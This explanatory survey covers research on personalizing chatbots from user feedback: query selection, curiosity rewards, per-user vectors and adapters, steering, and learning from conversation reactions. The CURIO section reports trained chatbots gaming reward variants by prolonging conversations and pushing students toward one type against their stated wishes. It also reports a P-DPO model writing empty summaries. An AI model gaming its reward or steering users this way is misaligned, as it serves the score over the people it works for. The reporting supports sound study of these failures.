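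With simulated users, answers to 15 questions chosen this way predicted preferences as well as answers to more than 40 random ones. A separate reward model for each user needed over 500 comparisons from that user to reach full performance. On the Attributes data, PReF and VPL scored about the same after five answers (77% and 78%), but PReF rose to 83% after ten and 85% after twenty, while VPL reached 80% after ten and then stopped improving. Shenfeld and colleagues describe these percentages as win rates in one place and as a measure of how well the model ranks pairs in another. They conclude that 10 to 20 questions are enough.

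They also tested PReF on real people, mostly science and engineering graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. There were 28 volunteers according to the main text, but the breakdown of individual results covers 25. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs of answers. PReF chose the first 15 pairs and used the volunteer's judgments to estimate their weights. Each of the other 15 pairs contained GPT-4o's default answer and a personalized version of it. To make the personalized version, GPT-4o rewrote the default answer many times with different pairs of traits, and PReF selected the rewrite that scored highest for that volunteer. The personalized answers had a 67% win rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

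That is good evidence that 15 answers can be useful, even with base functions learned entirely from simulated users. It's weaker evidence that the benefit came from personalization. The volunteers compared their personalized answer with an unrevised default, never with a revision selected for somebody else, so some rewrites may have suited this whole group better than GPT-4o's usual style. Some volunteers preferred the personalized answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent, perhaps because the seven attributes behind the base functions included nothing they cared about.

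### Asking during the conversation

PReF's questions take up the user's time before the chatbot has helped with anything. A human tutor would more likely start the lesson and ask along the way. Wan, Wu and colleagues (*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, 2025) trained language models to do this with a method called CURIO, which requires no ratings from the new user.

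CURIO pays the chatbot for finding out who it is talking to. After each exchange, a second language model reads the conversation so far and estimates the probability of every possible type of user. The researchers know the true type during training, because they assigned it to a simulated user. On top of the usual reward for a good conversation, the chatbot receives a bonus at each turn:

bonus = p_after(true type) − p_before(true type)

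With two types of student, the probability starts at 50%. If the chatbot asks how the student likes to learn and the reply raises the probability to 90%, the bonus is 0.4. A later remark that raises it to 95% adds 0.05. The bonuses add up to the final probability minus the first one, however many turns the conversation takes, so uninformative questions add nothing to the total.

Wan and colleagues also tried a bonus that gave the chatbot its current probability minus 50% at every turn. A chatbot at 95% receives 0.45 for each further exchange, so the trained model learned to prolong its conversations. Another variant rewarded certainty about the student's type whether or not the guess was right. The resulting teacher pushed students towards one type, and in one example it insisted on hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories.

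In the main experiment, the chatbot taught a topic to simulated students. Some preferred hands-on activities, and others preferred lectures or stories. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared these conversations with those of a chatbot trained without the bonus.

| Bonus | Win rate on personalization | Win rate on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability | 75% | 40% |
| Rise in the logarithm of the probability | 74% | 58% |
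| Probability at every turn | 63% | 41% |

Rewarding the simple rise in probability made the chatbot more personal but its conversations worse. The logarithmic version improved both, but Wan and colleagues chose which stage of each training run to test partly by conversation quality, which may have inflated the conversation scores.

A chatbot can easily distinguish two types of student by asking "how do you like to learn?" if they answer truthfully. Real users fall into more than two types, and a developer can't look up a user's true type to calculate the bonus. Wan and colleagues built a harder task, in which a chatbot recommends exercise to people with 20 attributes, only five of which matter. But the 88% success rate they report on that task was achieved by a scripted agent that followed a decision tree.

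A good score for personalization also doesn't mean that a student learned anything. In one sample conversation about the circulatory system, the chatbot finds out that the simulated student likes stories and proposes one about a superhero who travels through the body. The student responds with delight and says it expects to remember the lesson for a long time, but the conversation contains no facts about the circulatory system.

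### How often people rate

Cider Chat, a coding assistant for Google's programmers, has thumbs up and thumbs down buttons under each reply. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied the logs of 372 of its users over nine weeks in the spring of 2025. The developers sent about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations. They rated the replies to about 200 of those messages (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). The researchers say the developers rated so few because they lacked the motivation to interrupt their work.

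Each conversation belongs to one person, so at most 120 of the 372 developers, less than a third, rated anything in the nine weeks.

Papers on chatbots more often quote a different figure, that only 1% to 3% of users give explicit feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) takes it from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training chatbots from signs of dissatisfaction. *DRIFT* cites a May 2024 blog post by Tuomas Lounamaa on the website of Nebuly, a company that sells analysis of how people use language models. The AI Accelerator Institute's announcement of a February 2025 talk by a Nebuly employee, *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025), gives a lower figure, "less than 1%". Both numbers come from Nebuly, whose business depends on ratings being scarce, and the papers that repeat the 1% to 3%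 figure add no data of their own.

These percentages also count different things.

| Figure | Share of what | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | Turns | Cider Chat logs |
| 2% | Conversations | Cider Chat logs |
| At most 32% | Users, over nine weeks | Calculated from the Cider Chat logs |
| 1–3% | Users, over an unstated period | Nebuly blog post, by way of *DRIFT* |
| Under 1% | Users, over an unstated period | Announcement of a Nebuly talk |

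The share of users who give feedback means little without a time period, because it includes someone who rates one reply in a year. The share of turns that users rate is more useful for personalization, since it can be multiplied by how much a person uses the chatbot to estimate how many ratings they will give. Some buttons can get even less use than Cider's thumbs. Meta's "Love" reaction, for example, has a rate of about 0.1%. People also write some feedback in the conversation itself. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count that found such feedback in 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations.

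### Three years for ten ratings

The Cider developers gave one rating for every 180 turns, so ten ratings take 1,800 turns. The average developer in the sample sent 97 messages in nine weeks. At that pace, a developer would take a little over three years to give ten ratings.

That estimate depends heavily on how much someone uses the chatbot. A person who sends 50 messages a day would give ten ratings in just over a month, while someone who sends ten messages in nine weeks, and rates the same share of them, would need about 31 years. The sample leaned towards heavy users, because Nam, Salawa and Chandra included only people who made more than ten requests in the nine weeks, a threshold they based on the median. These people were also professional programmers using a coding tool at one company, and students or casual users may rate more or less often.

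The average doesn't show how many people never rate. If at least two thirds of users give no ratings in nine weeks, many of them will probably give none in three years either, and a method that relies on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings will never learn about them.

Even ten thumbs ratings are less useful than ten of PReF's comparisons. A thumbs up shows that a user liked a reply enough to press the button, but without a second reply to compare it with, the rating doesn't show what made the reply good. Ratings are also easy to predict if a user nearly always gives the same one. If nine in ten are thumbs up, each rating carries 0.47 bits of information on average, while an evenly balanced comparison carries a full bit. Users also rate whatever replies they happen to receive, whereas PReF chooses which replies to compare. In the simulations, it needed more than 40 random comparisons to match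 15 chosen ones. Even if a thumbs rating were as useful as a random comparison, a typical Cider developer would take about 13 years to give 40 of them.

All of this assumes the person's preferences stay the same in the meantime. A student who uses a tutor for one school year would leave before giving a third or fourth rating.

Pooled training doesn't have this problem. Cider Chat had over 10,000 users. If about half of them met the sample's threshold, they would produce about 2,700 ratings in nine weeks, or roughly one for every two people. A developer could still learn a lot from those ratings about which replies generally annoy people.

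### Does asking more often annoy people?

One way to get more ratings is to ask for them, but Chang and colleagues warn that asking often can reduce satisfaction. They cite *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (Zhao, Harper and colleagues, 2018), a field experiment with 1,508 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation website. The experiment randomly assigned users to one of six recommendation systems, some trained on star ratings and others on clicks. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the systems. The experiment also didn't vary how often the site asked for ratings, so it can't show how asking more often affects users.

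The closest result is that users who browsed through more pages of recommendations tended to be less satisfied. Browsing may be tiresome, or people may keep looking when they haven't found a film they want. Neither explanation has much to do with requests for ratings.

In the experiment, Zhao and colleagues first used a banner on the page to invite people to fill in their survey. They got too few responses, so they switched to a pop-up, which they showed to each user at most twice. A request that people can ignore bothers them little but also gets few responses. It is unknown how much the pop-up annoyed users.

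Other warnings about asking users for feedback rest on judgment. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) assume in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that direct requests can be disruptive. Microsoft, in its guidance for designers of AI products, gives the example of a driver, for whom stopping to give feedback could be dangerous. A chatbot that asked for a rating after every reply would very likely irritate people. But the claim that frequent requests lower satisfaction with chatbots doesn't have the experimental support that its citation suggests, and it doesn't establish whether one request a week would be too many.

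MovieLens also shows that people will rate many items under the right conditions. Participants gave about 61 ratings each. They were hardly typical, since they had volunteered for an experiment on a site where rating films is the main activity, but they also had a reason to rate because it improved their own recommendations. A chatbot user who clicks thumbs up or down usually sees nothing change. If ratings visibly improved that person's own chatbot, the Cider rate might greatly underestimate how often users would give them.

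### Who rates, and how reliably

People who give ratings probably differ from those who don't. A survey of ChatGPT users in *Constraining Participation* (2024) suggests that the chatbot's feedback features appeal more to frequent users and to people who know about AI or data science. Microsoft's guidance warns that users with moderate views may not give feedback. *DRIFT* also claims that raters often hold extreme opinions, but it offers no measurements.

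For pooled training, this skews the average towards the people who give ratings. Per-user training avoids that problem because each person's ratings only have to represent that person, but its benefits go first to enthusiasts who already know how to get what they want from a chatbot. Each person's ratings are also selective. Someone who rates replies only when delighted or furious provides no data on the mild preferences that matter in most replies.

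Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users to find out what stops them from giving good feedback. They identified four barriers, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability is a particular obstacle for students, who often can't tell whether an explanation of something they don't yet understand is correct. The researchers then built a chatbot interface with six aids aimed at these barriers. In a test where 20 people did two set tasks, it drew more frequent and better feedback than ordinary ChatGPT. The trial was small, but it suggests that low rates partly reflect the design of the feedback buttons. *Constraining Participation* points out that ChatGPT users at the time also couldn't revise their feedback if they later changed their minds.

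A user with a 73% chance of picking A, as in the brevity and warmth example, should give the same answer twice only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). The user would have to answer about 19 questions of that kind for the expected result to be two standard errors away from a coin toss. For a 90% preference, six or seven would be enough. This is one reason methods ask for ten or twenty comparisons instead of two or three.

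Testing those predictions requires asking the same person the same question more than once. Shenfeld and colleagues never showed a volunteer the same prompt twice, so their study can't separate people with weak preferences from people who chose carelessly. Older evidence from Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for conversational bots, gives some cause for concern. Users rated each conversation from 1 to 5 by how much they would like to talk to the bot again. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) reports that some clearly bad conversations received good ratings and vice versa, and that the ratings didn't correlate with the opinions users expressed during the same conversation. Ratings and comments measure somewhat different things, since a person may complain about one reply and still enjoy the chat, but a developer who trained on the ratings would have built a different bot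 from one who trained on the comments.

### What a setup questionnaire can replace

A chatbot could ask for all its comparisons once, when a user signs up. If each one takes half a minute, PReF's 15 would take less than eight minutes. The Cider developers gave about three ratings a year on average, so repeating the questionnaire annually would collect about five times as many judgments, and the questions would be better chosen. It would also reach people who never click thumbs up or down, if they finish it.

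Users could instead write down what they want, which is even quicker. PRISM's participants did this, and Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model as a judge to compare the two approaches. Answers that followed the participants' written instructions had a 62% win rate over answers with no personalization, while PReF's win rate was 77% after five comparisons and 80% after ten. The test favoured PReF, because simulated participants both made its comparisons and judged the answers. The answers also came from a model with 7 billion parameters, and today's chatbots would probably make better use of written instructions.

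Users reveal different things when they compare responses than when they describe their preferences directly. Shenfeld and colleagues reproduce the profile of one PRISM participant, who rated the importance of eight qualities from 0 to 100 and gave six of them, including factuality, safety and helpfulness, 100. Ratings like these don't show which quality the participant would favor when two conflict, whereas a comparison forces a choice. But the same person's written instructions asked the chatbot to be concise, point out mistakes, give bad news plainly, and admit when it had no useful feedback. PReF could not have learned the last of these preferences from any number of comparisons unless one of its base functions measured it.

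A questionnaire is also limited by its examples. PReF's volunteers judged single-paragraph answers to general test prompts they hadn't written, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, despite its faults, is a reaction to an answer the user actually needed. PReF uses the same weights for every request, so unless the base functions take account of the kind of request, it handles changing situations as poorly as any fixed summary of a user. Preferences also change as people gain experience, so answers a beginner gives on the first day may soon be out of date. Repeating the questions would catch some of these changes, but would take another eight minutes each time.

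## Changing the chatbot's answers for each user

A per-user reward model may predict that someone prefers short answers, but the chatbot will keep writing long ones until the developer uses that prediction to change its output. The most direct way to do this is to repeat the last stage of RLHF for each user. In *FaST* (2025), the chatbot writes several answers to each training prompt, the user's reward model ranks them, and the researchers fine-tune the chatbot on the ranking. They then repeat the cycle with the updated chatbot.

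A full copy of the chatbot for every user would take far too much storage, so developers usually train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The common kind, LoRA, leaves each large weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A:

W_user = W + B × A

Every user still needs a separate training run. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) notes that this limits how many people a developer can serve and how quickly the chatbot can adapt. Methods that need less computation share most of the training between users or leave the chatbot's weights unchanged.

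### One chatbot with a vector for each user

P-RLHF trains a single policy that receives a user vector along with the prompt. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers before processing it. P-RLHF puts ten extra lists in front of the prompt, which work like ten invented words whose meaning the model learns in training. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, the researchers trained the vectors and the policy together, using a personalized form of DPO called P-DPO. When user u prefers one answer to another, the loss starts from the margin

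m(u) = β log[π(winner | x, u) / π_ref(winner | x)] − β log[π(loser | x, u) / π_ref(loser | x)]

This is the expression inside the ordinary DPO loss, except that the policy now also depends on u. The full loss is

−α log sigmoid(m(u)) − (1 − α) log sigmoid(m(u₀))

where u₀ stands for an unknown user and gives the policy a generic vector. Each comparison trains the policy twice, once with the vector of the person who made it and once with the generic vector. The constant α, usually 0.5 in the experiments, sets the balance. Because the generic vector learns from everyone's comparisons, it makes the policy behave much like an ordinary DPO chatbot. When the researchers removed the second term by setting α to 1, accuracy for unfamiliar people fluctuated wildly during training.

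P-RLHF forms a known user's vector by adding a personal offset to the generic vector, so the offset only has to capture how that person differs from everyone else. For large populations, it can instead build each vector as a weighted mixture of, say, ten shared vectors, so it only has to learn ten numbers per user.

In one test, the researchers simulated ten people choosing between summaries of Reddit posts. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. On new pairs, P-DPO favoured the shorter summary for those three 94% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary DPO. But when it had to write summaries for them, it produced empty ones. The paper describes this as ideal, since an empty summary is the shortest possible. A real person who picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary, so a policy can match the recorded choices perfectly and still be useless to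 that person.

The ten people also supplied an average of about 2,300 comparisons each. For people outside the training data, P-DPO and ordinary DPO were right only about 55% of the time. VPL can estimate a newcomer's vector from a few comparisons, but P-RLHF gives newcomers the generic vector until the developer trains again. P-RLHF can also use a written description of the user, which may help in the meantime.

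### Merging models trained on different preferences

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, trained a separate policy for each of six preferences. These formed three opposing pairs: answers for a schoolchild or a PhD student, concise or thorough answers, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. GPT-4 supplied the training comparisons. To serve a user, the method averages the weights θ of the policies that match the user's choices:

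θ_user = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

For example, a student could get a model that averages the weights of the "schoolchild", "concise" and "friendly" policies equally. Averaging weights isn't the same as averaging answers, so the model may not combine all three qualities. Averaging works better when the policies started from the same model and their weights are still similar.

The advantage of merging policies grows with the number of preferences. Ten pairs of opposing preferences would need 20 policies but cover 1,024 combinations. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, they trained two more policies and could serve 16 combinations instead of eight. In 59% of comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the merged models' answers to those of a single model retrained on all 16 combinations.

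Crowdworkers preferred the merged models to a chatbot that was only given the preferences in its prompt, with a win rate of 62.5%. However, they preferred the single model trained on all eight original combinations to the merged ones, by 56% to 44%, while GPT-4's judgments slightly favoured the merged models. Personalized Soups also doesn't learn from a user's ratings. Users choose from a fixed list of preferences, and adding a new one requires training a new policy.

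### Steering the chatbot as it writes

A developer can keep the weights fixed, have the chatbot write several drafts, and show the user the one that the per-user reward model scores highest. This method can only select from drafts the chatbot would have written anyway. If one draft in 20 is concise, a batch of ten will contain a concise draft only 40% of the time.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefReward*, selected drafts with a profile that people can read. It consists of 41 style labels, such as "formal", "concise" and "humor". As a language model reads the user's past writing, PrefReward records how much probability the model gives to each label and averages the results. It then profiles ten drafts in the same way and picks the one with the lowest

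KL(draft's profile, user's profile)

PrefReward's gains were small. On product reviews generated with Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.316 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between the output and the review the user wrote, compared with 0.314 for no personalization. The method needs no ratings, but it assumes that people want text in their own style. That makes sense for a review in the user's name, but a student who writes in clipped, misspelled messages may not want explanations written that way.

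Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, steered the choice of each token instead. The chatbot proposes its ten most likely next tokens, a second model scores them for the user, and the system picks the token with the highest total:

log π(token | text so far) + β × w · φ(token, text so far)

As in PReF, w · φ is a weighted sum of qualities such as humour, but here it scores a single token. The constant β sets the strength of the steering. If the chatbot gives "Certainly" a probability of 60% and "Sure" 30%, the logarithms of these probabilities differ by 0.69, so the steering term must favour "Sure" by more than 0.69 for the chatbot to pick it instead.

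GPT-4 judged the answers in tests with simulated preferences for helpfulness, harmlessness or humour. PAD had an 84% win rate over the unsteered model, compared with 78% for writing the preference in the prompt. When the researchers asked for all three qualities at once, PAD's win rate was 78% and prompting's was 76%, but prompting did better on helpfulness. PAD took two to three times as long to write an answer and needed about 17 GB of extra memory. Raising β too far made answers less helpful and less harmless.

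### Putting a persona in the prompt

Putting a persona in the prompt doesn't require training the chatbot, whether the user or a model such as PLUS writes the persona. But the persona has to compress a long history, so it loses some details, as Gârbacea points out.

Training can also improve how a chatbot uses what it reads about a user. *FSPO* (2025) trains one shared model to personalize its answers using a few of the user's comparisons between answers, which are included in the prompt. The model therefore needs no further training for each new user. In a preliminary study with real people, its answers had a 68% win rate over the base model's.

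### Storage, speed and undoing changes

The figures in the table below are for a chatbot with 7 or 8 billion parameters that represents each token as 4,096 numbers, assuming two bytes of storage per number. The adapter size comes from *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026). The persona length is the average for personas written from past conversations in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

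| Stored for each user | Size per user | A million users |
|---|---|---|
| An adapter with 4.19 million weights | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| A P-RLHF vector, 10 × 4,096 numbers | 82 KB | 82 GB |
| A persona of 581 tokens, at four bytes each | 2.3 KB | 2.3 GB |
| Ten weights on shared P-RLHF vectors | 20 bytes | 20 MB |

*SPRInG* (2026) reports a similar size for one of its own adapters, about 6.2 MB. A company can easily afford 8.4 TB of disk space. Loading the right adapter when a user sends a message is harder, since 60 GB of free processor memory would hold about 7,000 adapters but more than 700,000 full P-RLHF vectors. The adapters also have to be trained, and if each took one minute on one processor, updating all one million would take almost two years of processor time.

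Training a separate adapter for each user would repeat much of the same work. Sui and colleagues found that 32 directions learned from some users' adapters, less than 1% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters. Their method, LINEUP, therefore shares a bank of components between users and fits only eight numbers (16 bytes) to each person. It outperformed separate adapters on all six tasks, but these tasks measured how well the model reproduced a user's past choices or writing, not whether the user liked its answers.

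Another way to avoid training each user's adapter is to generate it. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a network that reads examples of a user's writing and outputs a finished adapter. They designed it for phones, which can run a small language model but usually can't train one.

The methods also differ in when they do their computing and how they respond to change.

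| Method | Main computing cost | After new feedback | To undo a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private adapter | A training run for each user | Train the adapter again | Restore or delete the adapter |
| P-RLHF vector | One shared training run | Train again | Restore the old vector |
| Merged policies | A training run for each preference | Choose new weights; a new preference needs training | Restore the old weights |
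| Steering | Several drafts, or slower writing | Update the user's reward | Restore the old reward, or turn steering off |
| Persona | Extra text in every request | Edit the text | Delete the sentence |

Personalization in P-RLHF can't be undone as completely as the table suggests. Deleting a user's vector returns that person to generic answers, but the shared weights keep any changes from training on the user's comparisons. Deleting a private adapter removes all the changes from training on that user's data, provided the developer didn't also use the data elsewhere.

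### When training beats prompting

PRISM-X provides the best comparison using real people. Two years after PRISM's participants gave their original ratings, Kirk and colleagues invited 530 of them back to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, people rated a P-DPO chatbot 5.8 points above an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and chatbots with a persona in the prompt 3.6 points below it. Some persona chatbots used a 70-billion-parameter model, but none matched P-DPO. The personas added an average of 175 or 581 tokens to the prompt, compared with ten for the P-DPO vector.

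Most of P-DPO's lead, however, came simply from training on PRISM. Ordinary DPO on everyone's pooled ratings scored 4.3 points above the original model, so the personal vectors added only about 1.5 points. The persona chatbots had none of this training, and no chatbot in the experiment combined the pooled training with a persona. Length also affected the result, because people tended to choose longer answers and the persona chatbots wrote the shortest ones. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personas' disadvantage in people's first choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant, while P-DPO kept its lead over the original model. The experiment is therefore good evidence for training on a varied group's preferences, but weak evidence against personas.

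In a simulation with the six preferences from Personalized Soups, P-DPO also had a 70% win rate over a 7-billion-parameter model whose prompt stated the user's exact preference. The paper calls that model an "oracle", but a model can follow such an instruction badly. GPT-4 judged the answers, and P-DPO had learned from thousands of comparisons for each simulated user.

In Sui and colleagues' tests, adding relevant parts of a user's history to the prompt beat private adapters on one of six tasks, sorting news articles, with 81.7% accuracy against 80.1%. The adapters did better on the other five, including choosing tags for films (61.9% against 55.2%). Which method does best can also depend on the measure. Augenstein and colleagues found that a model with the user's examples in its prompt was the best at predicting the user's actual words, but the text it wrote shared the fewest words with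 the user's own writing.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) provides the clearest case for prompting. It tested how closely a model's answers matched each user's values. With Qwen3-8B, the correlation was 0.54 using a prompt based on the user's top values, 0.25 using an adapter alone, and 0.59 using both. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-8B follows explicit instructions better than their main model, leaving less for training to add.

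## Learning from what users say and do in conversation

Most users never press a rating button, but many react to an answer in their next message. They write "shorter", point out a mistake or ask again in different words. Developers can collect these messages without asking users for feedback, but they then have to work out which messages concern the previous answer, what the user disliked about it, and whether other users would dislike it too.

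### How much feedback conversations contain

Much of this research uses WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to share them in exchange for free access. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort users' messages from conversations that went beyond one exchange. Of these messages, 27.1% opened a conversation and 40.4% made a new request. Another 26.5% retried an earlier request with feedback, such as a correction or an extra detail, while 4.8% repeated one without feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise, since satisfied users often leave without comment. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of messages.

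The category is broad. In one example, a user asked what wearing a hood signified in a fictional world, then asked how different social classes there saw it. The second question could be feedback on an incomplete answer or just the next question. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for explicit opinions and found far fewer, while Liu and colleagues, who labelled a small sample by hand, found far more.

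| Count | Sample from WildChat | Follow-up messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Conversations with more than one exchange | 36% retries with feedback, 2% praise |
| Peng and colleagues | 10,000 follow-ups | 17% negative, 1% positive |
| Liu and colleagues | Second messages of 34 conversations | 88% |

The hand-labelled conversations were unusually long, at about six user messages each, which explains part of the gap. Automatic labelling also makes many mistakes, which end up in the training data if a developer uses the labels. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on full conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

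### Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI) to train on these conversations. A language model first reads a user's past messages and writes a persona of up to five points about how that person likes to be answered. In a sample of 5,000 users, 50% seemed to want expansive answers and 36% concise ones, while 85% seemed to prefer a serious tone and only 5% a casual one. The model inferred these preferences without anyone asking the users. If it was right, a shared chatbot could suit most users' taste in tone but not in length.

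One of RLHI's two ways of building training pairs uses follow-up messages that contain feedback. The model rewrites its earlier answer to address the feedback, then trains with DPO to prefer the rewrite over the original. The training prompt includes the persona and the conversation before the original answer but leaves out the feedback, so the model learns to give the improved answer without being corrected first.

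Many requests get no feedback. For these, the model writes 64 drafts, and a reward model that also reads the persona scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring drafts form the pair. With either method, all users share one set of weights, and the persona in the prompt personalizes the answers.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used conversations from 1,268 people for the rewrites. They kept only users who gave meaningful feedback. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, they replaced its answers with ones that Llama wrote to fit the surrounding conversation. The users had therefore complained about ChatGPT's answers, but RLHI corrected Llama's replacements, some of which may not have had the same fault.

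For the main test, OpenAI's o3 judged answers to 100 WildChat users with long histories. It inferred each user's preferences from earlier conversations, then compared the trained model's answers in the last five conversations with ChatGPT's originals. These are the win rates with a persona in the prompt:

| Training | Win rate on personalization | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 31.3% |
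| Rewrites made without the complaint | 54.6% | 47.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Drafts scored without the persona | 54.2% | 48.4% |
| Drafts scored with the persona | 62.3% | 52.5% |

Rewrites guided by users' complaints raised the overall win rate by 23.6 points, while rewrites made without the complaints raised it by 16, so the complaints account for about a third of the gain. Scoring drafts with the persona added eight points on personalization and four overall. Both comparisons rely on o3's estimate of what each person wanted, made with the same instructions that RLHI uses to write personas.

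Jin and colleagues also recruited ten people to judge 50 turns each. The judges preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They had not asked the questions themselves, so they could say which answer seemed better but not whether it suited the person who had asked. They also did not compare the RLHI models with the versions that ignored complaints or personas, so general improvement could explain much of the preference.

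Without quality filtering, the gain from complaint-guided rewrites fell from 23.4 points to 2.5 in the user-based test and from 17.7 to 3.3 in standard benchmarks. The researchers attribute the drop to unclear requests, harmful feedback, and feedback that contradicts what the user asked for earlier. The filter discards any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original, along with pairs that suggest a poor prompt, such as those with a short rejected answer. The reward model learned from conventional preference data, so RLHI still depends on annotators' judgments to decide which complaints to trust. Such a filter may also discard rewrites that reflect unusual tastes, which personalization is supposed to serve.

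### Learning from the next message by self-distillation

RLHI has to generate a new answer for every complaint. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) avoid this by having the model reassess the answer it already gave. They calculate the probability of each token in that answer twice, once from the conversation as it stood and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. The second calculation shows how likely the model would have been to write the same token if it had known what the user was about to say. Each token then receives an advantage:

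advantage = log π(token | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(token | x, earlier tokens)

Here x is the conversation up to the answer and o is the user's next message. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Researchers call this self-distillation because the model learns to imitate a better-informed version of itself.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. To use invented numbers, suppose the model first gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60%, and the objection lowers this to 3%. The comma's advantage is log(0.03 / 0.6), or −3.0, so training makes the model much less likely to continue after "YES". If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 90% to 95%, its advantage is only 0.05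 and training barely changes it, whereas a thumbs down would have counted against the whole answer.

An unrelated follow-up should have little effect. When one user asked for 27 × 4 after the model drafted an email, the advantages of the email's tokens were close to zero. The researchers show this pattern in a few illustrative conversations, and they note that a change of topic sometimes counts as weak approval.

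They also argue that the method maximises the user's hidden reward. Under idealized assumptions about users and models, the average advantage of an answer y is

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

However, Z depends on the answer, so the leftover term doesn't cancel as it does in DPO, where it depends only on the prompt. If an answer's reward rose by ten points whatever the user replied, both terms would rise by ten and the advantage would stay the same. The formula therefore doesn't establish that training favours answers with higher rewards, and the support for the method comes from experiments.

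Kleine Buening and colleagues tested only general improvement when they used real conversations. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 exchanges from WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an LLM judge compares answers with a reference model's, rose modestly from 49.3% to 51.9%, and it improved slightly on four other tests. Training on a random WildChat sample of the same size helped less. It raised the win rate to 50.7% but slightly lowered the score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts.

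All the personalization experiments used simulated users. In one, Qwen3-4B summarized Reddit posts for a user who wanted concise, casual answers suitable for a beginner. Qwen3-8B played the user and also judged the results. The trained model's win rate against the original was over 85% after 50 exchanges and over 95% after 200. The trained model also matched or beat a model whose prompt fully described the user's preferences. When the user's preferences were reversed after 250 exchanges, the model switched to the opposite style.

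Another experiment taught Qwen3-8B three compatible preferences in turn, including a dislike of emojis and a dislike of filler praise such as "Good question." Each preference was taught over 500 exchanges. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the user and the judge because smaller models were too unreliable. Qwen3-8B kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones.

These users were ideal teachers because the researchers instructed them to comment on every answer, briefly, and only on the preferences in their profile. Real people comment much less often. If 17% to 36% of their follow-ups contain feedback, collecting 50 reactions would take about 140 to 290 follow-ups, and many of those reactions would concern something other than those preferences. In the summary experiments, the same model also acted as user and judge, with the same profile and instructions to ignore factual correctness.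 The experiments therefore show that the method can learn a consistent preference from plain comments, but not how quickly it would learn a real person's preferences or whether the answers would stay accurate. Each user would also need their own copy of the changed weights, or an adapter.

### A reward model built from reactions

Peng and colleagues used WildChat to train a reward model, WildReward. Like thumbs ratings, these reactions come without a losing answer, so the researchers put them on a scale from 1 to 4: rejecting the answer, correcting an error, engaging with the answer, and expressing satisfaction. WildReward estimates the probability that the user's reaction will be above each level, and adds these up:

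r = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

An answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 would score 2.6. The researchers discarded messages that gave no clear sign of an opinion, leaving 186,000 labeled answers.

They also checked for users who had complained about a justified refusal, for example after the chatbot declined a dangerous request, and corrected the 572 labels affected, about 0.3% of the data. Without this correction, WildReward's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, so it had learned to score refusals low in general. A few hundred misleading complaints can evidently do great damage when they all penalize the same behavior. Tutors could face a similar problem, because students may complain whenever a tutor withholds the solution.

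On standard tests, the 8-billion-parameter WildReward did about as well as reward models that learned from annotated pairs. It was better at choosing factually correct answers over stylish wrong ones, but slightly worse than the best of those models at predicting human preferences (62.5% against 64.6%). When Peng and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on freshly generated answers, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 33.1% to 41.3%. A conventional reward model raised it to 37.9%.

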